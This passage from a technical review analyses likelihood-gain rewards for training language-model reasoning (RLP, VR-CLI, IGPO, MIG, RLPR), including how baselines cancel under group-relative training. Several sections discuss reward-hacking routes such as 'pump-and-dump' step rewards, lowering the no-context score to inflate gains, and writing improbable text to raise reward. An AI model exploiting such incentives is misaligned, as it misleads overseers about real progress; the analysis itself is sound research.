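The largest reported improvement is on Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2. The researchers took a checkpoint that had seen 19.8 trillion tokens, trained it with RLP on another 250 million, and compared it with the version trained normally to 20 trillion. The overall average was 61.32 percent with RLP and 42.81 without. With RLP, MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, rose from 54 to 79 percent, but AMC23, a mathematics competition test, fell from 71 to 57. After identical post-training, the overall scores were 68.09 and 65.31, so the lead shrank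 from 18.5 points to 2.8. Much of the early lead probably came from ability the model already had, which ordinary post-training would also have brought out.

Writing thoughts takes far more computation than reading a document, so a comparison on equal data favours RLP. A separate experiment matched the computation too. Its averages leave out one of the five mathematics tests, which is why the untrained model scores higher here than above.

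| Training of Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Tokens of text | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.19 |
| Next-token training, equal data | 170 million | 35.01 |
| Next-token training, equal computation | 6 billion | 38.04 |
| RLP | 170 million | 43.36 |

RLP also beat reinforcement pre-training, an earlier method that gives a reward of 1 for predicting the next token correctly and 0 otherwise. RLP scored 43.35 against 41.69 with equal data, and 42.86 against 35.68 with equal computation. These comparisons test the whole method, including the long thoughts. The thoughts have to be long. The average was 42.17 percent with a cap of 2,048 tokens but 11.50 percent with a cap of 64, far below the untrained model.

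### Percentage improvement on a book chapter

In *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, Gurung and Lapata (2025) use an entire chapter of a novel as the target, which is harder to score than a single token or a short answer. Their policy reads a sketch of the plot, a summary of the story so far, notes on the main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It then reasons and writes a detailed plan. A frozen copy of the starting model scores the real next chapter with and without the plan. The scorer receives only the plan, not the reasoning that led to it.

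They call the method Verifiable Rewards via Completion Likelihood Improvement (VR-CLI). It uses *perplexity*, the exponential of the average loss per token:

$$\text{PPL}(y^* \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n} \log \pi(y^* \mid x)\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The improvement from a plan z is the percentage by which perplexity falls:

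$$I = 100 \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{PPL}(y^* \mid x, z)}{\text{PPL}(y^* \mid x)}\right)$$

Substituting the definition of perplexity shows how this relates to the gain:

$$I = 100 \times \left(1 - e^{-\text{gain}/n}\right)$$

VR-CLI is therefore implicitly a baseline-subtracted reward. It depends only on the gain per target token, and when that gain is small, I is almost exactly 100 times the gain.

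Gurung and Lapata then convert I into one of four rewards. The last column gives the gain needed to reach each level for a 2,000-token chapter.

| Improvement in perplexity | Reward | Minimum gain, 2,000 tokens (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 percent | 0 | – |
| 0.05 to 1 percent | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 to 2 percent | 0.9 | 20.1 |
| 2 percent or more | 1 | 40.4 |

A very small improvement thus earns half of the maximum reward. Gurung and Lapata wanted to encourage promising plans early in training, when large improvements are rare. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's plans made perplexity 0.06 percent worse on average. The steps also discard information, since a plan that improves perplexity by 5 percent earns no more than one that improves it by 2 percent. Because the scorer is frozen, each chapter's no-plan perplexity never changes, and the software needs to compute it only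 once.

The data came from 30 books published in or after 2024, to reduce the chance that the models had been trained on them. Of these, 22 supplied the 1,004 training chapters and four supplied the test chapters. Training raised the average improvement in perplexity from 0.68 to 1.68 percent on science fiction and from −0.33 to 0.60 percent on historical fiction. These changes are small, but most words in a chapter hardly depend on the plan.

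The frozen model also wrote new chapters from the plans, and people who work in creative writing compared them in pairs. The estimated probability that a reader would prefer the chapter from a trained model's plan was 76.5 percent against a chapter written without a plan, and 64.7 percent against one from an untrained model's plan. When readers judged how believable the characters were, the probability against no plan was only 46.7 percent. Each comparison used 20 judgements, so these estimates are very uncertain. Across 60 pairs, the difference in perplexity improvement had a rank correlation of 0.33 with readers' preferences. The score seems to be related to quality, but too weakly to replace human judgements.

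A plan could also raise the chapter's likelihood without being specific to it, for example by describing the usual style of novels. Subtracting the no-plan baseline doesn't correct for this, because that baseline is computed without the plan. The follow-up *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) adds a contrastive term, which lowers the reward when a random chapter from another book also has a high likelihood given the plan.

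### The previous turn as the baseline

All three of these rewards give one number to a whole context. A search agent may make several queries before it answers, and a single number does not show which of them helped. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, dealt with this by scoring the reference answer after every turn. In their method, IGPO, a turn consists of some reasoning, a search query and the documents that the search returns. The policy is the scorer, and ℓ is the mean log-probability per token of the reference answer:

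$$\ell_t = \frac{1}{n} \log \pi(y^* \mid x, z_{1:t}), \qquad r_t = \ell_t - \ell_{t-1}$$

Each turn's baseline is the score after the previous turn, and the baseline for turn 1 is the score from the question alone. The software always inserts the same short thought, "Now there's enough information to answer", before the reference answer. Because both a turn's score and its baseline include this thought, the agent gets no credit merely for switching to answer format.

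Suppose the question is "In which country was the inventor of the modern ballpoint pen born?" and the reference answer is "Hungary". The numbers in this example are invented.

| Turn | Score ℓ | Reward for the turn |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | −3.0 | – |
| 1. Finds the name László Bíró | −1.8 | 1.2 |
| 2. Reads an unrelated page | −2.5 | −0.7 |
| 3. Finds Bíró's birthplace | −0.2 | 2.3 |
| 4. Reads about an older American patent | −0.9 | −0.7 |
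| Total | | 2.1 |

The total of 2.1 is the final score minus the first, −0.9 − (−3.0). This is no coincidence. In a sum of successive differences, every intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the two ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{m} (\ell_t - \ell_{t-1}) = \ell_m - \ell_0$$

The turn rewards *telescope*, so they add up to the gain per token of the whole search. An agent therefore cannot increase its total by lowering the score and then restoring it. The earlier ceiling also applies to the total. All turns together can earn at most −ℓ₀, which is 3.0 in this example, so a very informative turn leaves less for later turns.

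The numbers that actually drive IGPO's updates do not telescope so neatly. For each question, the software standardises the rewards of all turns in all rollouts, subtracting their mean μ and dividing by their standard deviation σ. It then credits each turn with its own standardised reward plus those of later turns, multiplied by a discount factor for each turn of delay. If the discount factor is 1 and turn T is the answer, the search part of turn t's credit is

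$$\sum_{k=t}^{T-1} \frac{r_k - \mu}{\sigma} = \frac{\ell_{T-1} - \ell_{t-1} - (T - t)\,\mu}{\sigma}$$

The term (T − t)μ depends on the number of remaining search turns. Each additional turn incurs a penalty of μ/σ when the average turn helps, even if that additional turn does no harm, and receives a bonus when the average turn hurts. With a discount factor below 1, the intermediate scores also no longer cancel completely.

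Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026) raise related objections in *A²TGPO*. Early turns start from little evidence and later ones from a lot, so the typical reward size changes with position, making a common mean a poor standard. Credits summed over different numbers of turns also differ in scale. A²TGPO therefore compares each turn only with the same-numbered turn in other rollouts for that question, and divides each sum by the square root of the number of terms. It also replaces IGPO's log-probabilities with their exponentials, so the reward becomes a difference of probabilities, as in RLPR. Across seven question-answering datasets and three models, they report average improvements over existing reinforcement-learning methods of 1.75 points on questions that need several facts and 1.69 points on questions that need one.

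IGPO rewards the final turn separately, using the answer's word overlap with the reference (F1). Without the turn rewards, when every rollout in a group fails, all the rewards are equal, so the advantages are zero. Wang and colleagues found this to be common in small models. The turn rewards are differences in likelihood, which still vary within such a group. Wang and colleagues report that on seven question-answering datasets, three of them not used in training, IGPO consistently outperformed agents trained on final answers alone or with other step rewards.

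*CIGPO* (Dou, 2026) tested the same idea on a small scale, with a frozen scorer and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that chose which documents to read from a fixed collection. On 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, the untrained model had an F1 of 0.252. Training on the final answer alone raised this to 0.430 after 50 steps, but by step 150 every output broke the required format and F1 was zero. With the turn rewards, F1 reached 0.518 after 200 steps.

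Most of the improvement over the untrained model seems to come from better formatting. Dou scored badly formatted outputs as zero, and the share of valid outputs rose from 40.9 to 87.7 percent. Dividing F1 by that share gives an average F1 among valid outputs of 0.62 before training and 0.59 after. The questions the untrained model answered in a valid format may have been easier, so this does not prove that its answers were as good as the trained model's. Still, the clearest benefit of the turn rewards in this experiment is that training did not collapse. The groups contained only two rollouts, which makes equal rewards unusually likely, and Dou did not test larger groups.

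Other work uses the same kind of comparison for different purposes. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the change in the answer's likelihood to pick out promising partial searches and continue them with more rollouts. For agents that interact with a user, *InfoPO* (2026) hides the feedback from a turn and measures how much the agent's next action changes. This requires no reference answer, but feedback that pushes the agent toward a wrong action would also count as informative.

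### Credit only for a new best score

A different group, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied step rewards to written reasoning. Their method, Marginal Information Gain (MIG), requires the policy to mark the start of each step, so that the software can score the reference answer after each one. The baseline is the highest score so far:

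$$h_k = \max(h_{k-1}, \ell_k), \qquad g_k = \max(0,\, \ell_k - h_{k-1}), \qquad h_0 = \ell_0$$

A step earns something only if it makes the reference answer more likely than it was at every earlier point. These rewards telescope too, because each g is the increase in h:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k = h_K - h_0 = \max_{0 \le j \le K} \ell_j - \ell_0$$

In the ballpoint example, MIG would give the four turns 1.2, 0, 1.6 and 0, for a total of 2.8 instead of 2.1. Turn 3 gets 1.6 instead of 2.3 because the other 0.7 only recovered what turn 2 had lost. Turn 4 is no longer penalized. The total is now the gain at the best point in the search rather than at the end.

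Wang and colleagues introduced the running maximum to prevent "pump-and-dump" behaviour, where a policy lowers the answer's likelihood and then earns credit for raising it again. With plain differences, this behaviour could mislead a method that judges each step in isolation, but it could not raise the total reward, because the loss cancels the recovery. A method that ignored negative differences would give a reward of 3.5 in the ballpoint example, and more for each further drop and recovery. MIG avoids this without giving negative rewards. However, reasoning that reaches the right answer and then abandons it keeps its full score.

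For this reason, MIG is only part of the training signal. The full method adds separate rewards for a correct final answer and for the required format, plus a small amount of supervised training on rollouts that meet both conditions. The step reward applies only to the reasoning tokens and has a weight of 0.01, compared with 1 for the other rewards. The default version adds up each rollout's step rewards, compares the totals within a group of eight rollouts, and applies the result to all of a rollout's reasoning tokens, so despite the name, each step does not get its own advantage.

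In the main test of transfer, Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters were trained on a broad set of questions and then evaluated on four text benchmarks. The results for the 3-billion-parameter models are below.

| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 60.1 |
| Answer likelihood after the complete reasoning | 60.5 |
| MIG and format reward only | 63.0 |
| Correct-answer and format rewards | 63.9 |
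| Full method | 65.1 |

MIG alone did slightly worse than an ordinary correct-answer reward, and the combination did best. Wang and colleagues attribute MIG's lead over the plain likelihood reward to crediting individual steps. But both methods reduce a rollout to a single number, and the no-context score is the same for all rollouts in a group, so the methods differ in that MIG uses the highest score along the way and the plain reward uses the last. MIG may do better because the maximum is less sensitive to a poor ending, or to noise in any one measurement. A variant that distributed the same total among individual steps averaged 64.4, compared with 64.9 for the matching version without distribution. The evidence that crediting individual steps matters is therefore weak, and each of these figures comes from one training run.

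On the 7-billion-parameter model, the full method averaged 73.5 percent and the correct-answer reward averaged 70.8 percent. A separately trained model that scores reasoning steps reached 77.5 percent, but it chose the best of 16 answers to each test question. Scoring the answer after each step lengthened training by about 7 percent in a timing test on the smaller model.

For questions about images, Wang and colleagues add a second control. After the policy writes its reasoning, the software scores the reference answer once with the real image and once with a blank one. A smooth function converts the difference between these scores to a value between 0 and 1, which multiplies the step and correct-answer rewards. An answer that is just as likely without the image therefore earns less, even if it is correct. In a model with 3 billion parameters, this control raised the average on four visual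 benchmarks from 56.1 to 59.0 percent, although accuracy on ChartQA, a chart-reading test, fell by 0.9 points.

### The designs side by side

The five main designs all compare a target's score under two contexts, but only RLP uses the plain difference between the target's log-probability with a context and without one.

| Method | Target | Scorer | Baseline | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLPR | Reference answer | Policy | Question without reasoning | Difference of mean token probabilities; negative values become 0 |
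| RLP | Next token of a document | Policy, with a lagged copy for the baseline | Text without a thought | Difference of log-probabilities; can be negative |
| VR-CLI | Next chapter of a book | Frozen copy of the starting model | Story information without a plan | Percentage fall in perplexity, converted to 0, 0.5, 0.9 or 1 |
| IGPO | Reference answer | Policy | Score after the previous turn | Difference of mean log-probabilities for each turn, standardised and summed over later turns; separate F1 reward |
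| MIG | Reference answer | Policy | Best score after any earlier step | Sum of new-record improvements in mean log-probability; separate correctness and format rewards |

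## When the baseline changes training and when it cancels

All rollouts for a prompt share the same target, so they also share the same empty-context baseline. Subtracting it from every reward in the group doesn't change how far each reward is from the group's average. In group-relative training, the most common kind, the baseline therefore has no effect unless another step comes between the subtraction and the comparison with the average.

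### One baseline for the whole group

Let $R_i = \log \pi(y^* \mid x, z_i)$ be the raw reward of rollout i, and let $b = \log \pi(y^* \mid x)$ be the baseline. The baseline has no index because neither the prompt nor the target changes from one rollout to the next. With gains as the rewards, the group-relative advantage is

$$(R_i - b) - \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \neq i} (R_j - b) = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

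The sum has G − 1 terms, so their average contains exactly one b, which cancels the other b. The four contexts from the two-token example show this cancellation numerically.

| Context | Raw log-likelihood | Gain | Raw minus group mean | Gain minus group mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: reasoning | −0.62 | 1.69 | +0.62 | +0.62 |
| B: bare assertion | −0.03 | 2.27 | +1.21 | +1.21 |
| C: filler | −1.31 | 0.99 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
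| D: misleading text | −3.00 | −0.69 | −1.76 | −1.76 |

The standard deviation is 1.11 nats in both cases, so GRPO's advantages are identical too. The bare assertion gets the largest advantage with or without the control.

Besides a shared constant, GRPO removes any positive factor common to the whole group, because it divides by the standard deviation. Dividing each target probability by the no-context probability would therefore change nothing. Yu and colleagues make this argument about a different step in RLPR, dividing by the length of the reference answer, which they call redundant under GRPO but possibly crucial for algorithms without group normalisation. The same reasoning applies to their base score, except for the clipping.

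A group-relative trainer therefore never uses the information that a context was worse than none. If every context for a prompt hurts, the least harmful one still becomes more likely. *RLP* defends this with an example of four equally likely thoughts with rewards of −0.80, −0.60, −0.50 and −0.30. One update raises the probability of the last thought from 0.25 to 0.293 and the expected reward from −0.55 to −0.528. *RLP* also proves that, for small steps, the expected reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of the rewards. The proof is sound, but subtracting a shared baseline does not change the variance, so the proof applies equally to the raw log-likelihood.

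In the example's later rounds, the best thought's own reward rises to +0.05. *RLP* supplies these higher rewards as inputs rather than deriving them from the update, which makes a thought more frequent but does not directly make it more useful.

### Training without groups

Some policy-gradient methods weight each rollout by its own reward and make no comparison within a group. The expected update is then $\mathbb{E}_z[R\, \nabla \log \pi(z \mid x)]$, where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's weights. Subtracting b adds this term:

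$$-b\, \mathbb{E}_z[\nabla \log \pi(z \mid x)] = -b \sum_z \nabla \pi(z \mid x) = -b\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

Subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled context leaves the expected update unchanged, because the probabilities of all possible contexts sum to 1 and the gradient of a constant is zero. It does change the variance of the update.

Suppose the policy chooses among contexts A to D with equal probability and has one adjustable score for each. With raw log-likelihoods as rewards, the total variance of a one-rollout update is 1.77. Using gains, which subtract the no-context score, reduces the variance by 17 percent, to 1.47. Subtracting the average raw reward instead reduces it by 65 percent, to 0.62.

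Subtracting the no-context score can also increase the variance of the updates. It reduces variance only if the score is closer to the average reward than zero is. For 37 × 58, the target's log-probability was −0.92 after some working and −6.91 without it. If most rollouts score about as well as the one with working, raw rewards are near −0.9 and gains are near 6, so subtraction makes each update much noisier. The control is therefore a poor way to reduce variance on the questions where written reasoning helps most.

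### Steps that let the baseline through

RLPR's clipping is one such step. Context D has a mean token probability of 0.30 and the base score is 0.35, so clipping raises D's reward from −0.05 to 0. The effect is small here, since D's distance below the group mean shrinks only from 0.36 to 0.32. It is larger when most rollouts score below the base, as in the following group, which has a base score of 0.60.

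| Mean probability after reasoning | GRPO advantage, raw reward | Reward after subtraction and clipping | GRPO advantage, clipped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −1.37 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 0.45 | −0.34 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 0.55 | +0.34 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 0.70 | +1.37 | 0.10 | +1.73 |

The third rollout now becomes less likely instead of more likely, because it did worse than no reasoning. This is arguably what an empty-context control is for, and it happens only because of the floor at zero. But the floor also gives a slightly harmful context the same reward as a very harmful one. MIG has a similar floor, since its running maximum starts at the no-context score.

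When prompts are filtered by reward spread, subtracting a baseline and then applying a floor can change which prompts the model trains on. Subtraction alone leaves the standard deviation of the rewards unchanged, but a floor can only reduce it. In the table, it falls from 0.146 to 0.043. Yu and colleagues use a filter with a scale of 0.5, which probably drops prompts whose spread is below half the moving average. If that average were 0.10, the prompt in the table would pass the filter on its raw rewards but fail on its clipped ones.

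Thresholds, such as those between VR-CLI's four reward levels, work similarly. Suppose four plans give a chapter perplexities of 19.95, 19.85, 19.70 and 19.50. If the no-plan perplexity is 20.00, the rewards are 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 and 1. If it is 19.80, they are 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.9. Changing the baseline keeps the plans in the same order but changes the gaps between their rewards.

The baseline also doesn't cancel if it is multiplied by a quantity that varies between rollouts. If a correctness score $c_i$ multiplies the gain, the reward is $c_i R_i - c_i b$, and the last term is no longer constant within the group. A baseline is also not constant if the software computes it from the rollout itself. Yang and colleagues list a method called Direct Reasoning Optimization that scores the target after a masked version of the reasoning. If the masked text keeps the length of the original, for instance,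 rollouts of different lengths have different baselines.

VeriFree also trains the model on the reference answer, weighted by the raw reward, and a baseline could change training there too. Subtracting a constant from that weight changes the expected update. The zero-sum argument does not apply because the reference answer is fixed text, not a sample from the model. After the misleading context D, the weight would go from 0.05 to −0.05, and the model would learn to make the correct answer less likely after that context.

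### Comparisons across prompts and targets

A trainer may also compare rollouts across a whole batch, such as one containing the digression and the search for divisors from the prime-number question, along with the multiplication.

| Rollout | Raw log-likelihood minus batch mean | Gain minus batch mean |
|---|---|---|
| Search for divisors | +0.37 | −1.86 |
| Digression | +0.16 | −2.06 |
| Multiplication | −0.53 | +3.93 |

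On raw rewards, the useless digression scores above average and the useful multiplication scores below average. Subtracting the baseline corrects this but puts the divisor search, which was also useful, far below average, because its target could gain at most 0.22 nats. Over many rollouts, these prompt-level offsets average out of a plain policy gradient, so they mostly add noise. They don't average out when a researcher uses the scores to choose data, for example by keeping only the best-scoring rollouts for supervised training. A raw cut-off of −0.5 nats would keep the digression and discard the multiplication, while a gain cut-off of 0.5 nats would do the reverse.

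How much each prompt contributes to training is a separate matter, and subtraction does little about it. In another paper from the VeriFree group, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, show that reinforcement learning with 0-or-1 rewards, including GRPO, implicitly weights questions by the model's accuracy and so favours easy ones. A reward equal to the target's probability has a similar bias. If P is that probability averaged over the policy's contexts, then

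$$\nabla P = P\, \nabla \log P$$

so a prompt with P = 0.9 has 900 times the weight of one with P = 0.001. Subtracting the no-context probability leaves these weights alone. Dividing by it would change them, unless the trainer then divides by each group's standard deviation. The multiplication would count 1,000 times as much as before and the prime-number question 1.25 times.

The clearest case for a baseline is a comparison between different targets. Each candidate answer then has its own no-context score, and the difference between two gains is

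$$\text{gain}(y_1) - \text{gain}(y_2) = (R_1 - R_2) - (b_1 - b_2)$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the raw log-likelihoods of the two candidates. The last bracket is zero only if the candidates were equally likely to begin with. Suppose a passage raises the probability of "radium" from 0.25 to 0.30 and of "polonium" from 0.01 to 0.10. The raw score favours "radium", while the gain favours "polonium", by 2.30 nats to 0.18. "Radium" is still three times as likely, but the passage is much stronger evidence for "polonium".

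Which score is better depends on whether the initial preference reflected bias or knowledge. Holtzman and colleagues' correction also gives each answer its own baseline, and its results are mixed.

Baselines that depend on the candidate affect training whenever the software ranks different responses to the same request, for example to build preference pairs. They also create an incentive to write unusual text. Context can raise a target's log-probability by up to 13.8 nats if its no-context probability is one in a million, but by at most 0.7 nats if that probability is 0.5. If the policy chooses both the context and the target, it can raise its reward by writing something improbable in the context and repeating it in the target, which a fixed reference answer prevents.

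### Explaining the RLPR ablation

The main experimental evidence for subtracting the baseline is the RLPR ablation. When Yu and colleagues used the plain mean probability as the reward, accuracy fell from 55.4 to 52.7 percent on TheoremQA and from 56.5 to 54.1 percent on Minerva.

Yu and colleagues say they use GRPO by default, and under GRPO the baseline subtraction itself cancels. They introduced it to remove the influence of the question and the reference answer on the raw score. Both are the same for all eight responses in a group, so subtracting the group mean already removes that influence.

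Something other than the subtraction must explain the drop. The ablation also removed the clipping at zero, which could be responsible either directly or through its effect on the filter. A separate ablation gives some support for the filter explanation. Training without the filter lowered TheoremQA by 2.9 points and Minerva by 1.4, so the choice of prompts does seem to matter in this setup. But Yu and colleagues did not test subtraction without clipping, which would have separated the effects of the two.

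The 2.7-point difference between the two models may also be due to chance. Each model attempted 747 TheoremQA questions twice, which gives its accuracy a standard error of up to 1.8 points. Because both models answered the same questions, the estimate of the difference is more precise than those standard errors suggest. Still, the difference is not large, and the paper reports no repeated training runs that would show how much it varies.

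A last possibility is that the trainer was not quite GRPO. The paper's gradient formula weights each response by its reward without subtracting a group mean, and in training done that way, subtracting the baseline would have changed the noise. The floor seems the most likely explanation, but the ablation doesn't settle the question. It supports RLPR's clipped reward as a whole but provides little evidence about the baseline alone.

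Yang and colleagues also caution that, although subtracting the base score in this reward corrects for an association with the baseline, it "does not identify a causal effect of the trace". For a fixed scorer, deleting the trace is an intervention, and the difference in scores is its effect. But the deletion removes the argument, format, length and any stated answer together, so the difference cannot show that the reasoning was responsible. Under GRPO, Yang and colleagues also give the subtraction too much credit, because the group mean controls for the same association without a no-context pass. Their table of methods omits the floor from RLPR's reward, and without the floor the base score would have no effect on a GRPO update.

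### RLP's lagged baseline

*RLP* argues that a lagged no-thought baseline discourages reward hacking, and compares it with two alternatives. A frozen copy would fall too far behind the model being trained, and its poor predictions would make gains artificially easy. Using the current model would push the log-ratio toward zero and "invite degenerate strategies". A copy that follows slowly is supposed to avoid both problems. If the reward rises for a spurious reason, the advantage disappears as the copy catches up, so only thoughts that really improve prediction keep a positive advantage.

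The choice of copy affects the reward. Suppose that, without a thought, a frozen copy of the original model gives a token a probability of 0.1, a lagged copy gives it 0.2, and the current model gives it 0.4. A useless thought leaves the current model's probability at 0.4, so its reward is 1.39 nats against the frozen copy, 0.69 against the lagged copy and 0 against the current model. In a design with a floor or a threshold, the useless thought would be rewarded if either older copy were the baseline. RLP's decay of 0.999 gives the lagged copy a half-life of about 690 updates, so useless thoughts could be rewarded for a long time.

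But RLP has no floor or threshold. Its pseudocode computes one no-thought score per document position and uses it for all 16 thoughts at that position. The advantage is proportional to a thought's reward minus the group's mean reward. The copy's no-thought score is part of both, so it cancels. The main experiments add no penalty for moving away from a reference model, so the copy doesn't affect the update that way either. With the same sampled thoughts, the update is the same whether the baseline is frozen, lagged, current or absent. The advantages in each group always sum to zero, and they don't shrink as the copy catches up.

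The appendix reports one experiment on the baseline, which varies how quickly the copy follows.

| Decay per update | Reported overall score (%) | Simple average of the mathematics and science scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 38.82 | 40.76 |
| 0.995 | 39.21 | 41.27 |
| 0.999 | 39.54 | 41.68 |
| 0.9995 | 39.20 | 41.24 |

*RLP* describes these results as a bell-shaped curve with a clear peak at 0.999. The reported overall scores are lower than the simple averages, except for the untrained model, where the two agree. Both columns peak at 0.999, and the spread in each is under one point.

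If the software follows the published algorithm, the decay cannot affect the updates, and this spread is ordinary variation between training runs. If the decay did cause the spread, the software must include a step missing from the published algorithm. No run used a frozen copy or the current model as the baseline, or went without a baseline, so the experiment does not test the claim about reward hacking. None of this counts against RLP's benchmark results, which depend on the with-thought score, but it does suggest that training does not need the second copy of the model.

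The lagged copy may still be useful for monitoring. The average log-likelihood after a thought can rise just because the model has become better at predicting the text, and a no-thought score helps separate that improvement from the contribution of the thoughts. The current model would be a better baseline for this, because the gain over a lagged copy includes the model's recent progress without thoughts.

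### Profiting from a worse direct answer

When the policy is also the scorer, the gain can rise either because the target becomes more likely after the context or because it becomes less likely without it. If the no-context probability falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the gain of every context goes up by 2.30 nats, although none of the contexts has improved.

*RLP* responds that the lagged copy can get worse only after the current model has, and that the with-thought score would immediately penalise this. This reply is incomplete because a model could get worse at predicting a token directly while staying equally good at predicting it after a thought. *RLP* also reports that perplexity on WikiText-103, a collection of encyclopedia articles, fell from 5.83 to 4.48 after training. That would be good evidence that direct prediction improved, but *RLP* doesn't specify whether the model wrote thoughts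 before predicting.

A better reason not to worry about RLP is that its updates act only on the probabilities of the thought tokens, so no part of them pushes the no-thought probability down. Prediction without a thought may still change, because both tasks use the same weights, but the update does not favour changes that make it worse. The same holds for a plain policy gradient with a fixed reward, where the baseline's expected contribution is zero.

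The situation is different if gradients flow through the reward. The full gradient of the expected gain has three parts:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_z[\text{gain}] = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\text{gain} \cdot \nabla \log \pi(z \mid x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_z\left[\nabla \log \pi(y^* \mid x, z)\right] - \nabla \log \pi(y^* \mid x)$$

The first part improves the contexts, and the baseline's contribution to it still averages to zero. The second part is supervised training on the answer after a context. The third part trains the model to give the correct answer less often when it has no context. Subtracting a group mean from the weights in the first part doesn't remove the third.

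This pressure does not weaken as the direct answer gets worse. For a single target token with probability p, the third part pushes down the token's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) with strength 1 − p, which approaches 1 as p approaches 0. The reward the model can gain this way is also unlimited, since log p has no lower bound. A difference of probabilities, like RLPR's before clipping, is less dangerous because the push has strength p(1 − p), which approaches 0 as p does, and the model can gain at most the no-context probability it started with.

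Stopping the gradient through the baseline removes the third part and keeps the other two. A frozen baseline has the same effect because its weights never change. A lagged copy does too, at least within a single update, since the gradient changes only the current weights. If the current model got worse, the copy would later get worse too, which would raise later rewards, but an ordinary gradient step does not include that delayed effect.

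People can reintroduce the incentive to lower the baseline by choosing checkpoints or training settings by average gain. A model that has become worse at answering directly then appears to reason better. Plotting the with-context and no-context log-likelihoods separately would show which one changed.

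## What to put in place of the missing context

A language model always scores a target after some preceding text, so a researcher who removes the generated context must choose what to put in its place. The simplest option is the bare question. Other options are an empty pair of reasoning tags, a neutral cue such as "The answer is", filler of the same length as the real context, reasoning written for another question, the real context with its words reordered, or a prompt without the question. The same context can have a large gain against one of these baselines and almost none against another. The choice of baseline affects training only where the baseline does not cancel, for example where the reward has a floor, but it always affects what an average gain means.

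### Format, length, topic and content

Let s(c) be the target's log-likelihood when the text c stands between the question and the target, with ∅ for no text at all. Intermediate inputs split the gain into steps:

$$s(z) - s(\varnothing) = \underbrace{s(\text{tags}) - s(\varnothing)}_{\text{format}} + \underbrace{s(\text{filler}) - s(\text{tags})}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{s(\text{borrowed}) - s(\text{filler})}_{\text{topic}} + \underbrace{s(z) - s(\text{borrowed})}_{\text{content}}$$

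Each input shares more with a real context than the one before. Empty tags have its format, and filler inside the tags, such as a row of dots, also matches its length. Reasoning borrowed from another question on the same subject adds the subject's vocabulary and style, and lacks only the content specific to this question. The steps from one input to the next telescope, like IGPO's turn rewards, so they add up to the gain.

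Shuffling the words of the context splits the content step further. A shuffled context keeps all the original words, including the answer if the original gives it, so the difference between the two measures the effect of word order alone.

The table applies this to the two-token example. The probabilities for the bare question, context C (filler) and context A (reasoning) are the same as before, and the others are invented.

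| Text before the target | Target probability | Log-likelihood | Step (nats) | Feature added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | −2.30 | – | – |
| Empty reasoning tags | 0.20 | −1.61 | 0.69 | Format |
| Filler in the tags (C) | 0.27 | −1.31 | 0.30 | Length |
| Reasoning from another question | 0.30 | −1.20 | 0.11 | Topic |
| Context A, shuffled | 0.45 | −0.80 | 0.41 | Specific words |
| Context A | 0.54 | −0.62 | 0.18 | Order |

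Of context A's gain of 1.69 nats, 1.10 would come from features that any well-formed context on the subject has. But this split depends on the order of the steps. Filler might have a different effect without tags than inside them, which would change the length step but not the total.

A neutral cue mostly affects the format step, because it signals that an answer comes next. If both passes contain the cue, as in IGPO, its effect largely cancels. A cue that appears only in the baseline pass would probably raise the baseline and so lower every gain.

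A baseline prompt without the question credits the passage with the question's effect as well as its own. In the earlier "Canberra" example, the question raised the answer's log-probability by 13.71 nats, while the encyclopedia passage added only 0.10. This baseline can still be useful for comparing different answers to one question.

### When the bare question is the unfamiliar input

The main danger of using the bare question is that a model trained to reason first may rarely have seen an answer directly after a question. Its instructions may even rule this out. For example, the system prompt that Kwiatkowski and colleagues used tells the model to reason inside one pair of tags and then answer inside another. An answer directly after the question breaks this format, so its probability may be low even if the question is easy. Any well-formed context then produces a gain just by restoring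 the expected format.

Context C, for example, gains 0.99 nats without any relevant content. A text like C, which has only the form of a real context, is a *placebo context*. If C replaces the bare question as the baseline, its own gain becomes 0, and the gains of the reasoning, the bare assertion and the misleading text become 0.69, 1.28 and −1.69 nats. This removes the reward for format, but the bare assertion still scores highest.

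When the reward has a floor, this also changes the update. The next table uses RLPR's clipped difference of mean token probabilities with GRPO. The base score is 0.35 for the bare question and 0.60 for the placebo.

| Context | Reward, bare question | GRPO advantage | Reward, placebo | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: reasoning | 0.40 | +0.34 | 0.15 | +0.10 |
| B: bare assertion | 0.635 | +1.36 | 0.385 | +1.60 |
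| C: filler | 0.25 | −0.31 | 0 | −0.85 |
| D: misleading text | 0 | −1.39 | 0 | −0.85 |

With the placebo, training discourages filler almost three times as strongly. But it also discourages the misleading text less and favours the bare assertion more, so a better-matched baseline does not improve every part of the update.

The bare question is sometimes the more familiar input. Kwiatkowski and colleagues' untrained models predicted answers better without reasoning, so their no-context baseline was, if anything, too high. During a long training run in which every scored answer follows some reasoning, the bare question may become the less familiar input. The average gain could then rise even if the reasoning did not improve. Scoring the target after empty tags as well as after the bare question would help detect this.

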